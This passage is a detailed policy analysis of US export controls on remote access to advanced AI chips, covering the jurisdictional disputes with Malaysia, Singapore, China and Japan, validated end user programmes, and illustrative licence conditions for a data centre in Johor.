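The rule applies to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not cover sales inside the United States. Tan points out that this holds even if the buyer is a foreign company's subsidiary. A Chinese cloud company can therefore have an American subsidiary build a data centre in Virginia and fill it with Nvidia's best chips, or it can rent chips there from an American provider.

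The estimate that US data centres supply about 13 per cent of China's remote access comes from the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research initiative. According to Rogelberg, the centre attributes most of that share to ByteDance, which it expects to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips from American providers by the end of 2026. At 40,000 TPP per chip, that is

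60,000 × 40,000 = 2.4 billion TPP,

or 200 times the threshold for data centres abroad. The centre's range is wide, from 10,000 to 200,000 chips, but even the lowest figure is 33 times the threshold.

Rogelberg also reports a SemiAnalysis forecast that Chinese spending on computing in US data centres will reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026. That forecast is hard to reconcile with the centre's figures. At the $80,000 per chip that Tencent reportedly pays, 60,000 chips would cost $4.8 billion and 200,000 would cost $16 billion. ByteDance may be renting more than the centre estimates, or SemiAnalysis may be counting buildings and other companies' contracts.

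Some of these chips may not serve Chinese AI laboratories. ByteDance still owns 19.9 per cent of TikTok's US business, which needs computing power to choose videos for its users. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems from its rule abroad, so extending the rule to data centres in Virginia would not necessarily end those rentals.

In May 2026 Tan warned that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States instead. BIS has since imposed such a restriction. What mainly deters them from renting in the United States is that American agencies can collect intelligence more easily there, but a company that has lost its chips in Malaysia may accept the risk.

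Both versions of RASA would let BIS regulate rentals in the United States. The House's 2024 bill did so explicitly, by covering items regardless of their physical location. The current House bill lacks this phrase, as Hamamoto (2026) notes in *Does letting someone use a GPU over the network count*, a column for the Japanese compliance company TIMEWELL. The omission probably makes little difference, because a chip in Virginia is under US jurisdiction anyway and the bill covers foreign persons who use such a chip from somewhere else.

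A Chinese company's American subsidiary is a harder case because the EAR do not treat a company incorporated in the United States as a foreign person, even if its parent is in Beijing. If the subsidiary's staff in Virginia trained a model on its own chips, neither bill would clearly apply to the training, but both would apply once engineers in Beijing logged in.

The President could also act without Congress by using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Justice Department's Data Security Program, which also applies inside the United States, is based on that act, as was the unfinished 2024 proposal on identity checks for American cloud providers. The Chip Security Act would not help because it deals only with chips abroad.

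### How US law follows a chip abroad

A chip that leaves the United States stays under the EAR wherever it goes next. But factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips, and many of these travel to Malaysia without ever entering the United States. BIS regulates them through the foreign direct product rule, which brings a foreign-made item under the EAR if the item meets conditions on three points:

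- **Product.** The item has to be of a listed kind. For AI chips, this means the chips in entry 3A090 and the computers that contain them.
- **Technology.** Its makers must have produced it directly with certain US technology or software, such as a chip design program. It is also enough if a major piece of equipment in the factory is itself the product of such technology.
- **Destination.** The item has to be going to a listed place or company. For advanced AI chips this condition is always met, because BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope in November 2026.

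Almost every factory that can make advanced chips uses some American machines or software, so the condition on technology excludes very few of these chips. A Taiwanese manufacturer that ships servers to Johor, in Malaysia, therefore needs a licence from the US government. If the Malaysian owner of the servers later takes on large Chinese customers, the owner needs a licence too, although it may never have dealt with an American company. If the manufacturer had sent the same servers to Virginia, the new control would not have applied, because they would have been an import into the United States.

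The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used this technique more and more. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added rules of this kind for chip-making equipment and for certain companies on the Entity List.

### The sovereignty objection

Governments normally regulate what people do on their territory and what their own citizens and companies do abroad. When a Malaysian company rents servers in Johor to a Chinese customer, neither principle gives the United States jurisdiction. BIS instead bases its claim on where the chip, or the technology used to design or make it, came from.

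Other governments have long disputed this basis. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment made with US technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, and Washington lifted the measures later that year.

China now makes a similar complaint. Its foreign ministry called the November rule "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry accused Washington of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. Tan expects host countries to object as well, because they would lose revenue and relationships through customer checks, which would also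 extend US authority over infrastructure on their soil.

In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replies that the restrictions already exist and that companies should not be able to get around them through data centres in third countries. Supporters can add that nobody has to buy American chips, and that a seller's government may set conditions for the sale. This is a good answer for new shipments, where the buyer knows the conditions in advance, but a weaker one for chips that a data centre bought before November 2026. Buyers are also not entirely free to refuse the conditions when no other supplier has comparable chips.

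The rule also puts pressure on governments. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in its summary that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". Such countries could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the US export control system. The argument about conditions of sale cannot justify a tariff or quota on Malaysian furniture, which would have nothing to do with a chip's origin. The threat makes sense mainly because BIS needs local officials to do what its own officers cannot.

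China's objection is less persuasive because Beijing has adopted the same methods. In October 2025 it announced controls on foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths account for at least 0.1 per cent of the value, and on goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology. These provisions closely resemble the American rules on US content and direct products. Beijing has suspended its controls under the trade truce with the United States.

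### Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia told its companies to comply before it knew exactly what the rule required. On 18 November, two days after BIS released the text, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that data centre operators should follow it (AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026)). The country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, so it has a lot to lose if the supply of chips stops. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reported the same day that Johari was asking Washington to explain the licensing requirements and the provisions on serving third parties. His ministry planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects once it had an official answer (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged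 re-exports* (2026)).

By 1 December Malaysia had a more basic problem. Johari told parliament that his officials lacked proper records of who had the chips, and he asked the United States for the names of the companies importing them (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). The list would help Malaysia catch companies that send chips on to China, as Johari intended. But the new control on data centres depends on who rents the chips, which the list would not show.

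The same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said he would accept US conditions on American companies in Malaysia but not on companies from China or elsewhere, according to the Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He described the condition as a requirement that chips American companies produce in Malaysia go only to the United States. The November rule contains no such requirement. It concerns AI chips that arrive in Malaysia and the customers who use them there, and it applies to data centres whatever their owners' nationality.

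Anwar may have been describing a separate point in his trade negotiations, or he may have misunderstood the rule. Either way, his red line does not directly conflict with the rule's main provisions, since he was defending the right of Chinese companies to invest in Malaysia and make chips for their own markets. It could conflict with the less prominent, tighter presumptions that Morrison Foerster describes for companies that package and test advanced chips, because packaging is a large industry in Malaysia. US law could restrict a Chinese designer from having an advanced AI chip packaged in Penang even if the Malaysian government welcomed the business.

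Singapore's government does not enforce other countries' export controls, but it will act against companies that use Singapore to get around them or that break its own laws, and it is willing to help US officials carry out checks. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong explained this policy on 17 November (Tham, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, 2026). Singapore's trade and digital ministries said the same day that they were studying the new US rule and talking to affected companies and US authorities (Xinhua, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*, 2026).

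The policy had already led to one inspection. In June 2025 BIS officers visited Megaspeed, a Singaporean data centre company that US officials suspect of passing on restricted chips, and checked its goods, documents and compliance. Singapore's police and customs had been investigating the company since February over possible false declarations when it bought servers. False declarations are an offence under Singaporean law, but renting the servers to a Chinese company would not have been. Singapore can therefore admit American inspectors, but may be unable to bring charges itself if they find a Chinese tenant.

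Tham's figures also show why sales records are a poor guide to where chips are. In 2025 Nvidia attributed 22 per cent of its global revenue to Singapore, but only 1 per cent of its chips were in use there. Customers had most of the other chips they bought through Singapore delivered elsewhere. Wong was more concerned about the chips in use in Singapore, which local companies depend on. After a meeting on 17 November, the two governments agreed to work on arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology.

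### Retaliation from China

China has responded to earlier chip controls by restricting minerals. In December 2024, the month BIS added its new direct product rules, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these in chips and military equipment, and China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium. The rare-earth controls followed in 2025.

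In November 2026 the commerce ministry again threatened countermeasures, but a week later, on 24 November, it extended the suspension of the 2024 ban with three days left. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) points out that Beijing could have retaliated by letting the suspension expire.

Analysts quoted in the article give several reasons for this restraint. President Xi was due to meet President Trump again in December, and he wants stable relations before a party congress in 2027. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said China was being patient while Washington decided what to do, and would base its response on the harm to Chinese companies.

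That harm will become clearer in early 2027. China's pause on its additional rare-earth controls and the US suspension of the affiliates rule are both due to end on 10 January. Data centres with large Chinese tenants then need their licences by 17 February. If BIS refuses most of the applications, Beijing will know how much computing power its companies are losing, and it may no longer be bound by the truce. China's quiet in November is therefore weak evidence that it will tolerate the licensing rule.

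### How other export laws treat remote use

Datasection's contracts in Osaka also involve a conflict between two legal systems, because Japanese law does not appear to require a licence for them. Hamamoto bases this reading on Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which controls exports of goods. The act defines goods as movable property, and the servers stay where they are. It also controls the provision of technology, meaning information needed to design, make or use controlled goods, but the renter receives only processing capacity. A further provision covers services, but only those for processing or storing minerals, reprocessing nuclear fuel and treating radioactive waste.

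Japan is stricter about software. Under a circular from its trade ministry, a company provides a controlled program to someone as soon as it lets them use the program on a server, even if they cannot download it. BIS took the opposite view in its 2014 opinion on encryption software. A Japanese provider that rents bare chips to a customer in Shanghai needs no licence, but it may need one if it has installed controlled software on the machines. Teaching the customer how to tune a system can also count as providing technology.

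Hamamoto concedes that this reading is "a negative argument", because it relies on rentals not meeting any of the act's conditions. BIS said in 2009 that rentals were exempt from US controls, but no Japanese authority has made an equivalent statement.

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation covers goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. It defines exports to include sending software or technology electronically to a destination outside the EU, and making it available in electronic form to people there. Renting out raw computing power involves neither. If a provider offers a user in Shanghai controlled software on a German server, it is arguably making the software available, but it is unclear from the definition whether software counts as made available when the user never receives a copy.

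In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying a listed model abroad, but not access to it through a website, an app or a programming interface. A Chinese developer would need permission to install such a model in a data centre in Frankfurt, but not to let German users query it on servers in Shanghai. The draft exempts technology that is already public.

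| System | Renting out chips located at home | Letting a foreign user run controlled software or a listed model online |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No licence under the remote access rule | No export if the user receives no copy (2014 opinion on encryption software) |
| Japan | No licence, in principle | Counts as providing the software |
| EU | Outside the definition of an export | Arguably an export |
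| China (October 2026 draft) | Probably outside, because the draft lists technologies | Not covered |

The draft is much more permissive than China's data rules, which treat letting a foreigner query a database as an export. Like the Biden administration's control on model weights, the draft does not restrict online use, probably because foreign users of a chatbot pay for its answers and get no copy of the model.

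None of these systems requires a licence merely because a foreigner rents chips in the country. The American rule for data centres abroad is the exception, and BIS can't count on allied governments to enforce it under their own laws. If Datasection ignored the February deadline, Japanese authorities would probably have no offence to prosecute. The Japanese government also seems in no hurry to create one. Hamamoto reports that in January 2026 an official panel recommended better protection for data held in data centres, but warned against rules that would hold back their construction.

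### Would data centres switch to Chinese chips?

Critics of access rules predict that data centre owners will buy Chinese chips to avoid the American conditions.

There are currently too few Chinese chips for this to happen on a large scale. All the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026 provide less computing power than China was estimated to rent. Chinese companies also want these chips at home. If Huawei sold 10,000 of them to a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, that served Chinese tenants, it would have 10,000 fewer to sell in China. The sale would help Huawei win foreign business without increasing China's total computing power.

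Using Chinese chips would not necessarily free an owner from American law either. In May 2025 BIS warned that Huawei's Ascend chips had probably been made with US software or equipment without the necessary licences, and that anyone using the chips risked violating the EAR. Even a Malaysian owner that doubts BIS would ever punish it for this has a reason to avoid Ascend chips if it also wants to buy Nvidia chips, because BIS could refuse the licence.

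Host countries' purchases so far give the prediction little support. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's AI chips, but her office withdrew the remarks a day later. Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia. Singapore responded publicly to the November rule by asking for continued access to American technology, and Anwar responded that Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to develop its chip and electronics industries. A government that hoped to switch suppliers soon would have had a good opportunity to threaten to do so in its response.

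The incentive also varies among owners. An owner whose customers are mostly Malaysian, Japanese or American can turn away its Chinese tenants and keep buying from Nvidia. One that depends on Chinese tenants has more reason to switch suppliers, but those tenants came to Malaysia mainly for chips they could not buy at home. Konstantin Pilz, a co-author of the Center for Technology and Statecraft's report, told Rogelberg that remote access is "still the best thing they can get their hands on". These tenants gain little from using Huawei chips in Johor rather than in Inner Mongolia, unless they need to serve users in Southeast Asia.

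The prediction could still come true later. Data centre owners replace their chips every few years, and a government that has had to ask Washington for a list of its own importers may want a second supplier by then. But Huawei would first have to make many more chips than its customers in China can use, and Epoch AI's forecasts of its output suggest that this is still several years away.

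## How licences and access permissions can be structured

A Malaysian data centre that keeps buying American chips depends on two kinds of permission. BIS permits a supplier to deliver the chips, or the data centre to put them to a new use, and the data centre's operator permits customers to log in. BIS can make its permission conditional on how the operator grants access.

### Tying the users to the licence

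The simplest connection is a licence condition, which ECRA allows BIS to impose on foreign as well as US persons. An operator that breaks it risks a penalty and losing future shipments.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also require a commitment from the chips' owner before delivery. Its AI Diffusion Rule would have created License Exception AIA, which would have let companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 allied countries receive advanced chips in those countries without a licence. The owner of the chips would first have had to certify that it would not rent anyone based elsewhere enough computing power to train a model using 10²⁶ operations. A data centre in Osaka could have rented a few hundred chips to a Brazilian company, but not a large cluster.

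The remote access rule defines taking on large restricted customers as a change in the chips' use. It therefore covers operators that never held a licence and so are not bound by licence conditions, such as a Japanese company that bought its chips freely in 2024. A licence condition can be far more detailed, because BIS writes it for one operator.

### Four kinds of government permission

With a licence per shipment, BIS examines one order and the customers behind it. With a licence exception, the exporter doesn't apply for a licence and decides itself whether the transaction meets published conditions. A validated end user (VEU) is a company that BIS has approved in advance, so any supplier can ship to it. A country quota limits the total computing power that a country's companies may import.

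| Permission | What BIS decides | When BIS looks at users | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence per shipment | One order | Before each order | Slow for an operator that buys often |
| Licence exception | General conditions | Afterwards, if reports mention them | Relies on the exporter's own judgement |
| VEU | A company and its sites | Before approval, then through reports | Approval can outlast the facts behind it |
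| Country quota | A national total | Never | Early buyers can use it up |

The AI Diffusion Rule used all four. Its exception for small orders, License Exception LPP, let a buyer outside the arms-embargoed countries import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. The buyer had to certify its running total, and the exporter had to pass the certificate to BIS. Buyers headquartered in the embargoed countries could not use the exception.

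Larger orders for countries outside the allied group counted against each country's quota of 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 to 2027 combined. BIS could double a country's quota if its government promised to protect the chips. Applicants had to show a purchase order, and licences generally lasted one year, which made it harder to reserve quota for chips that nobody had ordered.

Chips stopped counting towards the quota once a company had lost, broken, moved or resold them. This makes sense for hardware that burns out, but a company that smuggled its chips to China and reported them lost could then have imported more, unless BIS investigated the loss.

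### The data centre VEU of October 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) adapted an older programme for companies in India and China to cover data centres. A data centre could apply if it was in a country outside Group D:5 where advanced chips needed a licence. At the time, data centres in Saudi Arabia could apply, but those in Malaysia could not because chips could still go there without a licence.

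Crosby and López-Casero (2024), of the law firm Nixon Peabody, explain in *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* that exporters need no licence for shipments that match the approved company's entry, including its address and list of eligible items. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes this as one general authorisation in place of many individual licences. The data centre does most of the paperwork once, at the start.

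An applicant had to list its current and potential customers, unless the law prevented this, and disclose its dealings with blacklisted organisations. It had to describe who could enter the building, who could log in to the machines, how it would record and investigate incidents, and how it would keep out equipment from prohibited suppliers. It also had to state in a "technology control plan" how much computing power each use required. The applicant's national government had to assure the US government that the chips would be used safely.

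A committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State reviewed the application. If they agreed, BIS sent the company a letter with conditions suited to the risk. The sample conditions in the 2024 rule included a commitment not to give "entities or countries of concern" computing power above a set threshold. So BIS was prepared to limit rentals through individual approvals two years before it limited them for every data centre abroad.

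The company also had to accept inspections and report to BIS every six months. BIS could ask for an inventory of the chips, a list of customers, and an account of how they were using the chips. The company could move chips between its own approved sites but needed separate permission to pass them to anyone else. The reporting duties cover both layers, since the inventory shows where the chips are and the customer list shows who can use them.

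### The universal and national versions

Three months later, the AI Diffusion Rule split this programme in two. A universal VEU had to be headquartered in the United States or an allied country. One authorisation let it build data centres anywhere outside Group D:5 and Macau, as long as it told BIS about each new site 180 days before shipping chips there.

In return, it could put no more than 25 per cent of its total computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country there. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put up to 70,000 of them in Malaysia, and would have needed at least four countries outside the allied group to use its full 25 per cent. Because the limits were percentages, a company could increase the amount it was allowed abroad by building more at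 home.

A national validated end user (VEU) could be headquartered almost anywhere outside Group D:5 and Macau, but it needed approval for each country where it wanted to operate. Its limit in each country was an absolute amount of computing power, which rose from 633 million TPP (total processing performance) in early 2025, or about 40,000 H100s, to 5.064 billion in 2027, or about 320,000 H100s.

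A single approved company could eventually hold more than six times the quota shared by all unapproved companies in its country, and its chips did not count towards that quota. BIS openly intended the small quota to push companies into the programme, where it could monitor them and impose security measures.

BIS chose the limits to keep each national VEU about a year behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models, but its forecast was soon out of date. By November 2026, SpaceX's Colossus 2 had about 18 billion TPP, more than three times the limit for 2027. The comparison is rough because one site can train several models at once, but a limit fixed three years ahead was likely to become stricter or looser than BIS intended.

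The security duties never took full effect. The baseline obligations were due to start on 15 January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), but BIS had announced eight months earlier that it would not enforce the rule.

### Objections to the 2025 scheme

Under the new administration, BIS itself called the scheme "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler replacement, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. A Swiss company that wanted chips, for example, had to work out whether its order fitted under the annual allowance, whether the national quota had room, and whether to seek validation. The answer could change depending on what other Swiss companies bought.

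The limits are easier to defend for a hospital or a university than for a cloud company. A company needing fewer than 1,700 H100s a year could ignore most of the rules, and BIS published the limits years ahead so that larger buyers could plan. But the quota reserved no share for a cloud company whose investors want to know whether it can double in size.

Chip and cloud companies objected mainly to the limits on quantity. Nvidia argued that these limits would push foreign customers to other suppliers. Microsoft asked the new administration to drop the limits but keep the security standards. It is reasonable to treat the two separately, because locks and log-in checks directly protect against theft, while a quota only limits how much can be stolen. But locks and log-in checks can't stop a host government that changes sides from seizing a cluster, whereas a quota would limit how much computing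 power it could seize.

Allied and partner governments protested too, as Morrison Foerster notes. Poland, a NATO member, was outside the group of 18. BIS had chosen the group based on whether a country prevented diversion and whether its companies would use AI in ways that served shared interests. The first criterion can be checked against export records, but the second is a political judgement that an excluded government could do little to satisfy.

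Jenner & Block thought the concerns behind the rule were as important as ever after BIS abandoned it, and BIS has since returned to some of them. The remote access rule has no quotas, so it is simpler for a buyer in Warsaw to follow. Compliance is complicated for a data centre with Chinese tenants, because the operator has to trace parent companies, add up TPP across linked sites and recognise a recommender system.

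The abandoned scheme remained in the regulations for 18 months. The law firm Pillsbury says companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about complying with it. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office whether the press release announcing the end of enforcement was a rule that Congress should have had a chance to review. Operators have little reason to spend money qualifying for an approval system that one administration can suspend by press release.

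### What survived November 2026

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept License Exception ACM and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule. License Exception ACM lets private companies outside the embargoed countries receive advanced chips to develop, manufacture or store such products, but not to train AI models.

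| Permission | Created by | Status after the repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre VEU | Separate rule, October 2024 | Probably still available |
| Universal and national VEUs | AI Diffusion Rule | Removed |
| Country quotas | AI Diffusion Rule | Removed |
| Exceptions AIA and LPP | AI Diffusion Rule | Removed |
| Exception ACM | AI Diffusion Rule | Kept |

The original data centre VEU programme probably survives, because repealing the 2025 amendments does not by itself repeal the 2024 rule they amended. If so, it has become more useful. Advanced chips now need a licence to go to Malaysia and the other four countries named in the remote access rule, so data centres there meet the programme's basic test. Renting to restricted customers above the threshold needs a licence for a different reason, so an operator should still ask BIS whether validation would cover it.

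The remote access rule exempts American companies from the country requirement if their suppliers report, so they no longer need the universal version in these five countries. The exemption has no equivalent of the 7 per cent limit, so an American company could put a third of its chips in Malaysia.

### Access conditions on chips inside China

In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security set conditions on remote users for chips exported to China. Its rule lets exporters seek case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but the Blackwell chips that Tencent reportedly rents do not, because their TPP is about 40,000.

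Several conditions concern the chips. For each product, the total computing power exported to China may not exceed half the total that American customers have received, and the exports may not delay American orders. Samples from every shipment must be tested in the United States by an independent American laboratory to confirm that the chips are no faster than the exporter says. The relaxed policy applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must pass through the United States on their way to China.

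The other conditions concern who will use the chips. If a cloud company in Hangzhou wants 10,000 H200s, the American exporter has to give BIS a description of the company's know-your-customer procedures, which must keep out military and intelligence users, weapons programmes and organisations on the Entity List. The exporter also has to submit a list of intended remote users that are located or headquartered in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran. That list would probably include nearly all of the company's customers.

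BIS extended the conditions to what customers make with the chips. A buyer that rents out computing power may not transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. It also may not give prohibited users remote access to "any algorithm" trained on the chips. Read literally, that phrase includes a finished chatbot. BIS has thus used a hardware licence to restrict online use of a model, which the Senate version of RASA would not regulate.

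These conditions could not use a headquarters test, because it would exclude every Chinese customer. If the laboratory in Shanghai is not on any list and has no military ties, it could rent 2,000 H200s in Hangzhou as a disclosed user under the exporter's licence. Its subsidiary in Singapore would find it harder to buy the same chips, because BIS still presumes denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China.

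The conditions are hard to enforce. BIS says it will routinely confirm what applicants certify, but it cannot inspect a data centre in Hangzhou without the Chinese government's consent, and Chinese law may prevent the company from handing over its customers' records. If the Chinese army uses the chips through a front company, BIS has little chance of noticing. The conditions are still useful as long as the buyer wants more chips, because they give BIS a clear ground for refusing the next shipment.

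### Which role a rule should name

The companies that own, guard, run and use a data centre can each do different things, so a rule has to assign each duty to someone who can carry it out.

| Role | What it can do | Suitable duty |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the chips | Sell or move them | Hold the licence and account for every chip |
| Landlord | Control the building and its power supply | Admit inspectors and report removals |
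| Physical security firm | Let people into the server hall | Keep entry records |
| System administrator | Open, limit and close accounts | Hold the licence with the owner and enforce limits on users |
| Key holder | Unlock machines or encrypted data | Register with the administrator |
| Tenant | Run its own software | Disclose its owners and any subtenants |
| Subtenant | Run software on capacity a tenant passes on | Pass the same checks as a tenant |

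In 2025, BIS said that the owner of the chips should apply for validation and that a separate operator needed its own. Others might have to give written assurances. Covering both owner and operator is sound because the one with the power to act may not have the incentive. An owner that has leased out its servers for five years may be unable to close an account, while an administrator on a service contract can close it but loses little if BIS refuses the owner more chips.

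In colocation, the tenant owns and runs the machines, so the landlord is a poor licence holder. Rules about keys should concentrate on those that let their holder create accounts or assign chips, because a tenant can hold the key to its own data without being able to take over anyone else's machines.

### Duties towards users

An operator can keep a list of customers it must refuse or a list of customers it may serve. An approved list keeps out new shell companies by default, whereas a refusal list lets them in until somebody identifies them. Approving every customer would be slow for an operator with thousands of them, so a licence could require approval only for customers using more than a set number of chips, say 50, and routine checks for the rest.

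Limits on subletting help keep computing power from reaching users who are not on the approved list. A licence can ban subletting, allow it only to approved users, or allow only one level of reselling. The last option keeps ordinary resellers in business while preventing resale chains too long to trace.

A log should record which account used which chips, when, and from what network address. It does not need the customer's data or programs. One line per chip per hour for 5,000 chips comes to

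5,000 × 8,760 = 43.8 million lines a year,

which fits on a memory stick. To make later changes visible, the software can add to each entry a short code computed from the entry before it. If someone alters a line from March, every later code stops matching, and an auditor who noted the code for June will see that. A false entry made in March would still pass, so the auditor should also compare the log with bills and electricity use.

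Suspension is the duty most likely to prevent harm, but closing a customer's account may not be enough. Training software regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model. If the customer can still download the last checkpoint, it can finish the job elsewhere. A licence could therefore require the operator to stop the job and block downloads until BIS decides. This would not stop the customer from using checkpoints it had already copied.

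### A licence for a data centre in Johor

Suppose a Malaysian company owns and runs a data centre in Johor and wants 5,000 new H100s, with an aggregate TPP of 79,160,000. It has these customers in mind:

| Customer | H100s | Counts as restricted computing? |
|---|---|---|
| Bank in Kuala Lumpur | 600 | No |
| Japanese carmaker | 1,000 | No |
| Reseller in Bangkok | 700 | Depends on its customers |
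| Singaporean subsidiary of the laboratory in Shanghai | 2,000 | Yes |
| Chinese online retailer's recommender system | 400 | No, because of the exception |
| Not yet rented | 300 | Depends on who rents them |

The supplier needs a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia, and also because the laboratory alone would exceed the threshold. BIS could refuse, or it could approve 3,000 chips on condition that the laboratory gets none. If it is willing to let the laboratory rent, it could combine terms from its earlier rules with some new ones:

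| Condition | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted customers may use at most 2,000 chips at any moment, apart from the retailer's 400 | Growth after approval, and disputes over how to add up customers | The operator cannot rent its 300 spare chips to Chinese firms |
| The licence names the laboratory and its subsidiary, and any replacement needs approval | A military user taking over the contract | Chips stand idle while BIS considers a new tenant |
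| The laboratory's chips form a separate cluster, and only the operator's staff can assign more | Borrowing of other customers' chips at night | The operator cannot share idle capacity |
| The reseller shows its customer list to an independent auditor and allows no further sublets | Restricted users hidden behind the reseller | Audit fees, and perhaps the loss of the reseller |
| The retailer certifies its use, and the operator checks its traffic | Training of language models under the recommender exception | Some loss of privacy, for a fairly weak check |
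| The operator keeps logs for five years and reports every six months | Unnoticed breaches of the limits | Staff time, and a record that thieves or competitors would value |
| Auditors may arrive unannounced and count the chips | Smuggling and invented reports | Disruption, and a need for the Malaysian government's consent |
| On notice from BIS, the operator suspends an account and blocks downloads within 24 hours | Completion of a forbidden training run | A mistaken notice could ruin months of lawful work |
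| The laboratory's 2,000 chips arrive six months after the rest | Loss of BIS's leverage once everything is delivered | Half a year's rent on those chips |

The ceiling and the separate cluster probably achieve the most for the effort they require. The operator can enforce both through the software that assigns chips to accounts, without inspecting the laboratory's work. The retailer's certificate is the weakest condition, for the same reasons that recommender systems are hard to recognise from outside.

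The delayed delivery deals with a problem that the other conditions share. Once all 5,000 chips are in Johor, BIS can punish a breach only with fines that are hard to collect in Malaysia or by refusing chips the operator may not want for years. If 2,000 chips are still to come, the first six-monthly report has consequences. At the 2023 price of $5 per chip-hour, the wait would cost the operator up to

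2,000 × 4,380 hours × $5 ≈ $44 million

in rent, so it would have to value the laboratory's custom highly to accept.

Most of the burden comes from one tenant, the laboratory. Without it, BIS could drop the conditions on the separate cluster and the later delivery, and set the ceiling for restricted customers at the ordinary threshold. The operator would lose 40 per cent of its planned rentals, but it could look for customers that need no special terms.

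An operator that orders new chips every year might prefer to become a validated end user so that it doesn't need a licence for each order. The Malaysian government would then have to assure the US government that the chips would be safe, which is difficult without proper records of who has them.
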